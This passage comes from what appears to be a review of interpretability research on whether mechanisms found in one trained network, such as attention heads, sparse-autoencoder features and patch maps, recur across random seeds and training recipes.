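Experiments with vision transformers provide the clearest counterexample. These networks divide an image into patches, represent each patch as a token, and usually take their final answer from an additional class token. One popular interpretability method applies the output layer to every patch token, as if it were the class token, and colours each patch by its score for the correct class. In a photograph of an elephant, one would expect the elephant's patches to score highest.

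In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested this expectation by comparing the average score of the object's patches with that of the background. They distinguish three regimes by how often the object scores higher.

| Regime | Images where the object scores higher | What it means for a user |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | At least two thirds | The map usually highlights the object, as expected |
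| Unexplainable | Between one third and two thirds | The map is no reliable guide to where the object is |
| Inverted | Less than one third | The map usually highlights the background, so a user may wrongly conclude that the network ignores the object |

In the unexplainable regime, a few examples can mislead. If the object scores higher in half of all images, three randomly chosen images will all look right one time in eight.

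Schaffer and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic images, each containing an object patch surrounded by random noise. The networks learned to match each image with a paired list of numbers, much as larger models match photographs with captions. The researchers tested 81 settings with three seeds each. In one setting, each seed fell into a different regime, although networks trained on the same task performed similarly well. Someone applying the method to these three networks could conclude that the first relies on the object, the second on the background, and the third on no particular part of the image.

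Schaffer and colleagues proved that this is possible by constructing a one-layer transformer that classifies its inputs optimally. One number in its weights, α, can take any positive value, or any value of −1 or below, without changing the network's outputs. Positive values give aligned maps on average, and negative ones give inverted maps. As α grows very large in either direction, the difference between object and background disappears. The training loss is the same for all these versions because it depends only on the outputs.

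The experiment shows that the seed can determine the regime, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Schaffer and colleagues display the individual seeds for only six of the 81 settings, and three seeds per setting are too few to estimate what share falls into each group. The recipe also matters. All 41 full-size image-and-text models they examined were inverted, while most image classifiers were aligned. But the object scored higher in 92.2% of images for one size of the DeiT classifier and in only 1.4% for a smaller size. The method therefore needs checking on each new network, using images where the object's location is known. Reversing an inverted map may not be enough, because in one layer of a large DINOv2 model the maps were inverted for animals and unexplainable for everything else.

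These results are compatible with those of Armstrong and colleagues. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's, which could correct for a reversed sign. The patch method instead assumes that patch tokens have the same relation to the output layer as the class token.

### Reseeding the tool instead of the network

The interpretability tool may have a random seed of its own. One widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, whose weights stay fixed. It learns a dictionary of directions a₁, a₂, …, aₘ and approximates each activation vector as

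f(x) ≈ z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ

For any one input, almost all the z values are zero. Researchers hope that each direction stands for a recognizable feature, such as being about tennis. The dictionary also starts from random weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn partly different features.

Disagreement between dictionaries trained on the same network can't show whether retraining that network would give it different features. But it does complicate comparisons between networks. Suppose dictionaries from two differently seeded networks share 50% of their features. If two dictionaries from the same network share only 55%, nearly all of the mismatch could come from dictionary learning. Without the same-network figure, a researcher might wrongly attribute the mismatch to differences between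 the networks.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation for unstable dictionaries. They assume a model builds its representations from a very large set of basic features, and prove that under certain conditions a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common ones. Two dictionaries should then agree on common features and differ mainly on rare ones.

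They tested this on two models that turn text into vectors, Gemini Embedding 2 and Nemotron, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

| Comparison | Directions with a match |
|---|---|
| 4,096-direction dictionary against all five larger ones, Gemini | 72.6% |
| The same, Nemotron | 69.4% |
| Dictionaries of equal size trained on different texts | 26–59% |

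These percentages compare dictionaries across sizes and training texts, so they are not match rates between seeds. They are still relevant because dictionaries of different sizes cannot start from identical weights, so a direction that appears in all six sizes was learned from several starting points. As the theory predicts, common features were more likely to recur.

Small dictionaries also combine features that larger ones separate. One feature in a 4,096-direction dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate features for these. Some differences between dictionaries may therefore come from merging the same basic features in different ways.

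Peng and colleagues also compared the largest dictionaries of the two models. Because the models use different coordinates, they matched features by whether they responded to the same texts. Of the 131,072 features, about 11,000 (8%) had a correlation of at least 0.7 with their match, and about 27,000 (21%) had a correlation of at least 0.5. These results are hard to compare with the near-complete transfer that Armstrong and colleagues achieved, because they tested three broad properties chosen in advance, while a dictionary contains thousands of narrow features. The low match rate also reflects differences between the dictionaries as well as between the models.

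### Agreement and faithfulness

A tool that gives the same answer with every seed may still describe the network wrongly. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, uses no random seed, so it gives the same directions every time on the same data. But when Peng and colleagues applied it to activations from different texts, at most 15% of the directions matched, with a median of 1%. Its repeatability on the same data comes from the method and is not evidence that the network computes with those directions.

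Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, treat faithfulness as a separate requirement. Their method divides a language model's weights into many simple parts that sum to the original weights. For any given input, only a few parts should be necessary, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output almost unchanged.

The words "any combination" matter because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose two parts contribute +5 and −5 to an output. Removing both has no effect, so they might appear unnecessary, but removing only one shifts the output by 5. With 20 supposedly unnecessary parts, there are more than a million combinations, and a random sample could easily miss a harmful one. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for the most damaging combination and train the decomposition to withstand it.

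A decomposition could recur perfectly across seeds and still fail this test of faithfulness if its training objective rewards the same wrong description every time. Two small dictionaries could also disagree and both be faithful, because each may have recovered a different subset of the features the network uses.

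## What one trained network can be evidence for

A description that is faithful to one trained network may be wrong about another. How much this matters depends on which networks a researcher wants to describe. Suppose a researcher trains a single six-layer network on question formation and finds an attention head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary just before the network produces the question. The researcher could make at least four claims based on this finding.

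| Scope | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| This network | It has such a head | Measurements on this network |
| Networks that behave like it | Those that follow the hierarchical rule have such a head | Several networks that follow the rule |
| The recipe | Training this way produces such a head | Several runs with seeds picked at random |
| Transformers in general | Transformers that learn to form questions develop such a head | Many recipes, with several runs of each |

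Li and colleagues found such heads in some of their 79 question-formation networks, and having one was strongly associated with following the hierarchical rule. The claim about the recipe would therefore be misleading, because other runs of it follow the linear rule and are less likely to have the head.

A claim's reference class is the set of networks it covers. Idiographic research describes a single case, while nomothetic research seeks general laws. Trott considers interpretability mostly nomothetic because many of its researchers hope to find circuits that recur across models.

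*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction for test scores, between an "artifact" (one set of trained weights) and the "procedure" that produced it. Because thousands of papers report on BERT but mostly use a few released sets of weights, Sellam and colleagues repeated its pretraining with 25 seeds. The original BERT, which is the most studied, beat all 25 new networks at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than all of them on a question-answering test. A 26th run of the same recipe would be the best or worst on any given task only one time in 13. Sellam and colleagues could not reproduce the original training exactly, so differences in the recipe may explain part of the gap.

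Claims about Transformers in general face a further sampling problem. Companies and laboratories release models for their own purposes, so even the full set of public models would be a skewed sample of possible models. Trott compares this to cognitive science, which has long drawn too many of its subjects from English speakers in Western, industrialized countries. Trott's study of previous-token heads covers only one family of models, a choice Trott defends by arguing that generalization should succeed there if it succeeds anywhere.

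Claims also have a scope in inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of changing a model's activations so that it refuses more requests. This shows that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state exactly which quantity they are estimating. For an ablation in a network f, it could be

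Δ(f) = average over prompts x of [score(f, x) − score(f without the component, x)]

A claim about one network f concerns a single value of Δ(f), while a claim about the recipe concerns the distribution of Δ(f) across seeds. Testing f on another thousand prompts makes the estimate of its value more precise, but that value is still one draw from the distribution.

### The argument against generalizing

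The case against generalizing from one network has four premises:

1. The recipe produces distinct groups of networks.
2. The groups differ in the property that the claim is about.
3. The researcher chose the network without knowing its group.
4. The claim is about the recipe or something wider.

If all four are true, the study supports the claim only for the group that contains the network, and the researcher doesn't know what share of runs belongs to that group.

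A claim based on one network may still be true of most runs. A network picked at random is more likely to come from a large group than a small one, so a single study is weak evidence about the training recipe. Suppose 60% of runs fall into one group and 40% into another, and two laboratories each analyze one run. They will reach opposite conclusions 48% of the time, even if neither makes a mistake.

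One trained network is enough to show that training can produce a certain mechanism, or to refute the claim that every run produces it. For example, a single network that adds by some other method shows that the Clock algorithm is not universal. Supporting a claim about what usually or always happens requires more than one network.

### What agreement between runs rules out

Suppose a researcher checks n runs and finds the property in all of them. Let s be the share of runs that lack it. The probability that n independent runs all come from the other group is (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for s gives the largest share that the data leave open at 95% confidence:

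s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs that agree | Share that could still lack the property | A study with this many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Most circuit analyses |
| 5 | 45% | |
| 9 | 28% | Trott, per model size |
| 10 | 26% | Baherwani and colleagues, per model size |
| 25 | 11% | Sellam and colleagues |
| 80 | 3.7% | Zhao and colleagues, per setting |

For more than about ten runs, the limit is close to 3/n. It falls below 5% after 59 agreeing runs and below 1% after 299.

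These limits are worst cases rather than best guesses. The limit for one run is 95% because, if 95% of runs lacked the property, a random run would still have it one time in 20. Someone who initially considered every share equally likely would put the limit at 78% after one run and 39% after five. Good theoretical reasons to expect runs to agree could lower the limit further.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent draws from one recipe and that nobody selected them by their results. Selection is a risk in interpretability because researchers prefer networks they can understand. If someone trains ten networks and analyzes the one with the cleanest circuit, the other nine don't count toward n. The Clock and Pizza comparison left out networks without clean circles, which is a selection of this kind.

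It also assumes that the test for the property is never wrong. If the test reports the property in 20% of the networks that lack it, the limit rises by a factor of 1/0.8, from 28% to 35% for nine runs. A single run then sets no limit, because one in five networks would pass even if all of them lacked the property.

The number of runs in a study depends on the claim being tested. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, which gives 100 runs for a claim about the fine-tuning recipe but only one for a claim about BERT's pretraining. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of their 25 pretrained networks five times per task, which gave 125 fine-tuned networks per task but only 25 pretraining runs.

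Training more seeds takes a lot of compute. Each of the 25 BERT runs took about 1,728 hours of processor time on Google's TPUs, and most developers of larger models release only one seed. Trott considers the objection that this makes generalizability too hard to study, and replies that difficulty doesn't make the question less important. Some model families include several seeds. When only one is available, researchers can still limit their claim to the network they studied.

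### Large models may not split

The evidence that a single recipe produces distinct groups of networks comes mostly from small networks. In the Qwen and Pythia experiments, every run of the larger models learned a skill that some runs of the smaller ones lacked. Li and colleagues, who mostly study small networks, say that scale reduces the effect of random variation but doesn't eliminate it. If this trend continues, the argument may not apply to the models people use.

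However, Pythia has only ten runs per size, so another group could still make up as much as 26% of runs. The runs also agree only in getting the right answer, which networks can do with different mechanisms, such as adding with different frequencies. Larger networks do not always split less, since the six-layer networks split on question formation and the three-layer ones did not. The question-formation runs of Zhao and colleagues still formed two groups when all the relevant copying sentences were of the type that encourages the hierarchical rule.

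The objection is probably right about simple structures that are useful for nearly all text, such as previous-token heads, but it is much less convincing for abilities that a model is barely large enough to learn.

### Different groups may share a mechanism

Two groups of networks that behave differently can still share the property a researcher claims to have found. For example, networks trained on question formation can contain subsets of attention heads for both the linear and the hierarchical rule, so a component found in one group may also be present in the other, where it has less influence on the output.

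Chughtai and colleagues provide evidence for this objection. They trained two architectures on seven mathematical operations, with four seeds each, and concluded that all the networks used the same algorithm. (Other researchers dispute what that algorithm is.) If the networks do share an algorithm, analyzing any one of them would have been enough to discover it.

But studying one network would not have been enough to predict the details. Chughtai and colleagues also trained 50 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. Most often, a network learned two representations, typically the sign and standard ones, but some networks learned others or more than two. None learned the six-dimensional representation. The network they had analyzed in depth used the sign and standard representations, but they needed the other runs to find out that this was typical. They conclude that interpreting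 one network is not enough to understand behaviour across networks.

More abstract claims are more likely to hold for other networks, but they are less useful for working with a particular one. Knowing that a network uses some set of representations doesn't tell an engineer which neurons to edit. Trott discusses a related objection, that two circuits count as the same if they have the same function, and agrees that function may be the only strictly necessary criterion. But Trott argues that agreement in timing, position or connections gives more confidence that a finding is robust.

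### Behaviour may reveal the group

Before choosing a network to study, researchers can run an out-of-distribution test to see which rule it follows, then limit their claim to networks that follow the same rule. This works well for question formation because six-layer networks usually score close to 0% or 100%.

Testing a network works only if someone already knows which test to run. For example, nobody expected the bracket networks that follow the first symbol. There is no complete list of the rules a large language model might have learned. Pretraining loss is not a substitute, as the Qwen runs showed.

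Networks that follow the same rule may also have components with opposite effects. Li and colleagues examined attention heads that track where a string of brackets violates the nesting rule. Some attend to the offending brackets in every string, while others do so only if the string also ends in violation. Both kinds are more common in networks that follow the nesting rule. When Li and colleagues made all the attention in a network uniform, accuracy on the unfamiliar strings fell in networks with the first kind of head but rose in networks with the second. A researcher who analyzed only one network might therefore conclude that attention supports the nesting rule or interferes with it, depending on the network.

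A behavioural test is therefore a good way to narrow a claim, but it doesn't guarantee that everything inside the group is alike.

### Similar rhythms from different circuits

Neuroscientists faced this problem decades ago. Marder (2023) writes in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* that early researchers who found one clear example of a connection between two neurons assumed other animals would have it too. Marder suspects that some wiring diagrams from 60 or 70 years ago are based partly on one or two observations.

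Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how much circuits with the same output can differ. They modeled a circuit that produces a three-part rhythm in the lobster's stomach, using three neurons and seven synapses (connections between neurons). They simulated every combination of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, a total of 20,250,000 circuits. They compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters.

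In 452,516 of the circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 features were within the range of the real animals. These working circuits included every combination of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength that Prinz and colleagues had tried, from zero to 100 nanosiemens. The seventh was above 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the working circuits. Someone who measured a single working circuit would get seven synapse strengths but couldn't tell that only one of them was tightly constrained.

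Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned in *Models wagging the dog* whether a database of simulated circuits can show how much real ones vary. Marder cites later measurements in real animals, where individual properties varied two- to sixfold. These measurements confirm that real circuits vary, but over a much smaller range than the simulated ones.

Crabs also provide a biological counterpart to out-of-distribution tests. At 11°C, the usual laboratory temperature, the stomach rhythms of all the animals look normal. When the temperature rises far enough, the rhythms break down differently in each animal, revealing differences that were present but not visible at 11°C.

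The comparison with animals supports the idea that similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms, but not that circuits fall into separate groups. Animals also differ in genes and experience, whereas training runs that use the same recipe differ only in their random choices.

When networks trained from different seeds fall into two groups, their average may describe neither group, as with the bimodal test scores earlier. Studying several networks and reporting the average may therefore not fix the problem of relying on one. Sellam and colleagues summarize a training recipe by its average score over seeds, and they suggest doing the same for questions such as whether removing attention heads harms performance.

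An average can fail to represent individual cases even when they don't form separate groups. *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002) describes 2,000 simulated neurons with random values for five conductances, which determine how easily different ions flow through the cell's membrane. Of these, 164 fired a single spike in each burst, but a neuron with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

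Averaging misrepresented the single-spike neurons because a neuron fires several spikes only if its sodium conductance and one of its potassium conductances are both high enough. One single-spike neuron had a sodium value of 400 and a potassium value of 20, while another had 50 and 100. Each neuron was low in one conductance, but their averages, 225 and 60, are both fairly high. Histograms of the separate conductances did not reveal the problem, because neither showed two classes of neuron. It became visible only when Golowasch and colleagues plotted the two conductances against each other. Averaging did work for neurons that fired several spikes per burst.

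A researcher who averages the importance of each component over many networks could make the same mistake. If each network relies heavily on either component A or component B, the averages describe a network that relies moderately on both.

### When only one network matters

A claim about a model in public use may not need to extend beyond that one network. If a company serves millions of people with a single set of weights, a study of those weights covers the whole population of interest, and other seeds are irrelevant. Trott accepts that generalizability is not a concern for this kind of idiographic research, which aims to describe a single case.

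This is the best reply to the argument, but a deployed model still receives inputs that nobody tested. In the bracket networks, making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings. Researchers who ran the ablation only on familiar strings could therefore have predicted little about its effect on unfamiliar ones.

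Developers also keep replacing their models. Trott quotes a 2020 essay in which Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

One response is to automate the analysis and repeat it for every new model. Chughtai and colleagues recommend moving in this direction if universality turns out to be false. Trott gives two replies to the objection that automation would make a theory of generalization unnecessary. The first is that such a theory would specify what makes two models alike, which is itself a goal of the science. The second is that automated analysis of many models would produce a huge amount of data, and researchers would need concepts to organize it.

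These replies explain why scientists would still want a theory, but not why a company that only needs to check its latest model would want one. Automated methods also have to generalize, which is a more practical problem. Researchers validate a method on some networks and then trust it on others, but the patch maps for vision transformers highlighted the object in some networks and the background in others. Unless the method works on the new network, automation doesn't remove the need to assume that a circuit recurs there.

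Whether a finding still holds after a model is retrained depends on what the retraining changes. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, and pretrained networks are relatively insensitive to small disturbances, so many internal structures will probably survive. But behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can still vary widely, as it did across the fine-tuned copies of BERT.

If the developer repeats the whole training recipe with a new seed, the new network is a fresh random draw. If 80% of seeds produce networks in the same group as the old one, the new network has an 80% chance of belonging to that group, and the chance that five successive retrainings all do is 33%. With only one network, the developer would not know that the share was 80%.

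A new version usually also has different data, a different size or a different architecture, so group shares measured on the old recipe may no longer apply. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating in advance the conditions under which a result should carry over. For the question-formation head, the conditions might be that the new network follows the hierarchical rule and has the same number of layers. An engineer could check both before relying on the old result, and then look for the head itself.

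## Interpreting a population of networks

An attention head can help predict how a retrained network will behave only if networks with such a head are known to behave differently from networks without one. Finding that out requires comparing many networks. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who average over seeds implicitly treat the differences between runs as noise. But researchers can also use those differences as data, and if the same training recipe produces networks that follow different rules, look for internal structures associated with each rule.

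Li and colleagues examined each network's attention on familiar inputs, then tried to predict which rule the network would follow on unfamiliar ones. They did this for 270 bracket networks and 79 question-formation networks.

### Heads that track violations

In a properly nested string, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point. Li and colleagues call a position where they do a violation. The bracket networks give their answer at a marker that ends the string, so the relevant quantity is a(j), the attention that a head gives to position j from that marker. A head tracks violations in a string if, for some threshold t, either

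a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) < c(j)

or

a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) ≥ c(j)

where o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. Such a head gives more attention to every violation than to any other position, or less. A head counts as hierarchical if it does this in at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. The bar has to be high because random attention will sometimes pass. If one of six positions is a violation, it will get the most or the least attention one time in three.

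There are two main types of head. A violation-detecting head always favours the violations. A sign-matching head favours them only if the last position is a violation, and otherwise favours the non-violations.

| String | Violations | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
|)((( (familiar) | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
|))() (familiar) | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
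| (()))( (unfamiliar) | 5 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |

Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, 8% had both and 2% had neither. No network had a hierarchical head in its first layer, so one-layer networks had none. None of the one-layer networks learned the nesting rule.

### Predicting the rule

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the unfamiliar strings, but only 68% of the networks that scored above 50% had such a head. The 50% cut-off also includes many networks that lean toward the nesting rule without following it consistently.

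These figures could be misleading because the networks come from different recipes. Suppose 80% of networks from recipe A have the head and 80% follow the nesting rule, while both figures are 20% for recipe B, and the head and the rule are unrelated within each recipe. If a researcher pools equal numbers from both, 68% of the networks with the head will follow the rule, compared with 32% of those without it. This association comes entirely from the difference between the recipes, and depth and weight decay could create a similar association here, since both strongly affect which rule a network learns.

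Li and colleagues tested for this by predicting the rule in networks held out from fitting. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the first test, they fitted on 150 randomly chosen networks and predicted the other 120. In the second, they held out all 30 networks with a particular combination of depth and weight decay.

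| Information used | Random networks held out | Whole combination held out |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The first column shows that knowing the recipe is more useful than looking inside the network. A third of the networks have only one layer, which gave all the predictors some easy cases.

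The second column is the better test of whether the heads add anything. Its 0.54 is a weak baseline, because the 30 held-out networks all have the same depth and weight decay. Only width still varies, and it had no significant effect on the rule, so the recipe-based predictor was almost bound to fail. But the head scored 0.73 among these networks, which differ mainly in seed, so confounding by depth and weight decay cannot explain the whole association. The association also appears in each of the five multilayer combinations with varied results, where the median network without a hierarchical head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of those with one.

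The attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, do not measure nesting, yet they predicted the rule about as well as the heads did. The heads are easier to understand but evidently no more informative about the rule.

### The same approach with English questions

The 79 question-formation networks were all trained with the same settings, so differences in settings can't confound comparisons between them. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads in the first three of six layers that, just before the question begins, put more than 20% of their attention on the main verb's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found at least one such head in 59 networks. These networks gave more hierarchical answers on average than the rest, and the difference stayed positive when they varied both thresholds.

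The prediction for individual networks is weaker than for brackets. Of the networks with the head, 76% scored above 50% on the unfamiliar sentences, and 85% of the networks that scored above 50% had the head. These percentages imply the following counts:

| | Above 50% | Not above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| With the head | 45 | 14 |
| Without the head | 8 | 12 |

Someone who predicted the hierarchical rule for every network would be right 67% of the time. Using the head to make the prediction raises this to 72%. When Li and colleagues instead used the head to predict whether a network belonged to the hierarchical cluster, the AUROC was 0.76.

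The training data may partly explain why 14 networks had the head without leaning toward the hierarchical rule. In every familiar question, the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that only finds the first auxiliary would also meet the definition.

### What happens when attention is flattened

Li and colleagues tested whether the bracket networks use their hierarchical heads by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. They changed all the heads at once so that each network received the same treatment, however many hierarchical heads it had.

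If the heads implement the nesting rule, flattening them should lower accuracy on the unfamiliar strings. Flattening lowered accuracy in networks with violation-detecting heads but raised it in networks with sign-matching heads. The two types are about equally strongly associated with the nesting rule, even though one supports it and the other interferes with it. Accuracy changed in the same directions when the researchers flattened one head at a time or replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

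Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that goes wrong on unfamiliar strings. The table of example strings makes the second idea plausible. Every unfamiliar string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head directs attention away from the violations, and the rest of the network gets less evidence that the string is badly nested.

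This result depends on classifying heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When Li and colleagues instead classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. The heads that predict the rule are therefore not exactly the same set as the heads that interfere with it.

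Flattening attention hardly affected performance on familiar strings, and the correlation between its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings was only 0.24. The correlation may be low partly because nearly all the effects on familiar strings were small, which leaves little variation to correlate. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks contain backup circuits that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. If so, an ablation that has no effect on familiar data is weak evidence that the ablated component is unimportant.

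The reversal did not recur in the question-formation networks. Ablating their heads changed out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, and all 59 networks kept perfect accuracy on familiar sentences. Li and colleagues therefore present the bracket result as proof that such a reversal can happen, without claiming that it is common.

### Whether a prediction needs a cause

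Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour on new inputs is worthwhile even when the internal structure used to make the prediction doesn't cause the behaviour. They compare this to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to a different response to painkillers without claiming that hair colour affects pain. They add that interventions can also mislead. Gene editing can activate a protein that suppresses tumours, so experimenters may unknowingly select cells in which that protein is defective. Ablation may likewise disturb more than the component under study.

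Joshi and colleagues defend the causal view. They distinguish three kinds of question, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before:

1. Association: do networks with this head tend to follow the nesting rule?
2. Intervention: does flattening the head change the answers?
3. Counterfactual: for this particular string, would the answer have been different without the head?

Evidence for one level doesn't establish the next, because something else may cause both the head and the rule. They accept that a method can work without a causal account, but argue that a researcher needs causal assumptions to know when the method should keep working.

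The best evidence for their side comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer individual questions correctly. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts. The researchers located the part of the model's internal state that carries the result of this comparison, then copied that part from a new question into questions the model was known to answer correctly. If the copied part consistently produced the model's answer to the new question, they predicted that this answer was right.

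On ordinary price questions, the causal method had an AUROC of 0.91. A classifier trained on the model's internal state at the end of the question, without regard to that state's causal role, scored 0.96. When the researchers changed the currency format, the causal method fell to 0.86 and the classifier fell to 0.63. The causal method gave the best predictions in eight of ten such changes across five tasks.

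This doesn't contradict the bracket results, because Huang and colleagues predict single answers within one network, whereas Li and colleagues predict which rule a whole network follows. Causal importance was not enough for good predictions either. Some early-layer features strongly affected the model's answers but predicted its errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

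A reliable association is enough for deciding which networks to test more carefully, but not for deciding how to change a network. An engineer who strengthened sign-matching heads to promote nesting might instead suppress it. Similarly, Biderman and colleagues regard successful prediction as a necessary but not sufficient sign of understanding training.

Ablating a structure in a finished network also doesn't show whether it helped the network learn the rule. Biderman and colleagues describe an experiment on this kind of question by Angelica Chen and colleagues, who had noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grammar improves. They changed when that representation formed during training and confirmed that it caused the improvement. Nobody seems to have tried this with hierarchical heads.

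Li and colleagues needed out-of-distribution test results from many networks to learn which structures go with which rule. Anyone who has such a test can also run it on the next network, so predicting the result from internal structure has limited practical use. Internal signs would be most valuable for behaviour that nobody has thought to test, but researchers have no results to learn from in those cases.

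### A finding rechecked in nine runs

Checking whether a finding from one network holds in others can take little extra compute if those networks have already been trained. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, distinguishes the meanings of ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", for example, the first word shows whether "lamb" means meat or an animal. For 504 pairs of sentences, they measured the distance between the model's representations of the ambiguous word, then checked how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were.

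Two heads in layer 3 stood out because their attention to the clarifying word rose as the model's performance improved. Rivière and Trott tested these heads in two ways:

- They changed the sentences. When they put "sort of" between the two words, one head still attended to the clarifying word, but the other mostly attended to whatever came just before the noun. Neither head reliably found clarifying words that were verbs or nouns.
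- They disabled the heads' attention. This lowered the variance explained in people's ratings by 0.03 more than disabling other heads in the same layer did. The intact model explained only 0.15 of the variance, so the effect was substantial.

In nine other seeds of the same model, performance rose at similar checkpoints, and attention to the clarifying word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest, so a claim that layer 3 performs this function would be wrong for about half of the seeds.

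Rivière and Trott describe the locations as bimodal, but the evidence for separate groups is weak for the same reasons as with Trott's previous-token heads, which also formed in layer 3 or 4 of this model. The two results may not be independent. Both studies used the same runs, and the recheck may have located many of the same heads, because the clarifying word in the original sentences always comes just before the noun.

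Rivière and Trott repeated only the measurements of attention and performance across seeds, not the changed sentences or the ablations. Nine runs therefore support the timing of the attention pattern, but only one supports its causal role in this model. Given the bracket networks, it would be risky to assume that similar attention has the same effect in every run.

### What each budget allows

Training many small networks is the only approach that can both measure each group's share of runs well and test many networks from each group. It can take little compute. The bracket networks took about 25 hours to train on one H100 graphics processor, or under six minutes each. The number of runs should depend on the smallest group of interest. If a group makes up 20% of runs, 44 runs give a 95% chance of including at least five of its members, but ten runs give only a 3% chance. Running one recipe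 many times is also better than spreading the same number of runs over many recipes, unless the study is about the recipes themselves. However, small networks trained on artificial tasks may not resemble the models people use.

**Public suites.** Researchers who can't afford to train language models can use runs that others have released. Van der Wal and colleagues released ten-seed Pythia sets with about 7,000 new checkpoints. *DataDecide* (2025) covers 25 training datasets and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds. Three runs give little information about one recipe, but a researcher can count how many recipes have seeds that disagree. If 20% of runs belonged to a second group under every dataset, the three seeds would fall into both groups for about 12 of the 25 datasets. Differences between the datasets cannot cause this disagreement, because the seeds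 are compared within each recipe.

Binary search can reduce the number of checkpoints such a study has to test. Baherwani and colleagues used it to find when an ability appeared, which takes about eight tests per run instead of 154. This works only if a run keeps the ability once it appears, so it would be unsuitable for runs that keep switching between rules.

How much networks disagree also depends on the inputs used to compare them. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured disagreement between networks by how much pooling the networks' predictions lowers the loss. In models from the *DataDecide* suite, seeds disagreed more on specialized material such as chess games and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text. They estimate that a tenfold increase in parameters reduces disagreement by only 17% to 37%. This slow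 decline suggests that comparing seeds will remain informative in larger models, though the measure doesn't show whether the networks form groups.

Partial reinitialization means resetting part of a trained model and training it further, as Zhao and colleagues did with Qwen2.5. It makes dozens of runs practical with a larger model. It works well for studying how the odds of relearning a skill depend on the data, but much less well for showing that a structure recurs. If all 80 networks have the same head in an early layer, they may have inherited it from the original model.

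Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also provide some support for the earlier concern that shared layers make the networks more alike. They found that networks that share more of their training before branching disagree less. Their branches differed only in the order of the later data, whereas Zhao and colleagues gave two parts of the model new random weights, so the size of the reduction in disagreement may be different for Qwen.

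**One network.** A study of a single network can still be useful if the researcher limits its claims as described in the last section. Repeating any ablation on unfamiliar inputs also helps. Another easy control is to apply the same method to the network before training. Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders and some methods for highlighting important parts of an image give plausible results even on networks with random weights. A pattern that appears in the untrained network can't be evidence of something the network learned.

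### What to report

A study of several runs should show the result for every run. Suppose that ablating a head lowers accuracy by 12 points in 28 networks and raises it by 28 points in another 12. The mean effect is zero, although the head matters in all 40 networks. A reader who saw only the mean and an error bar could conclude that the head does very little, but a plot with one dot per run would show the two groups.

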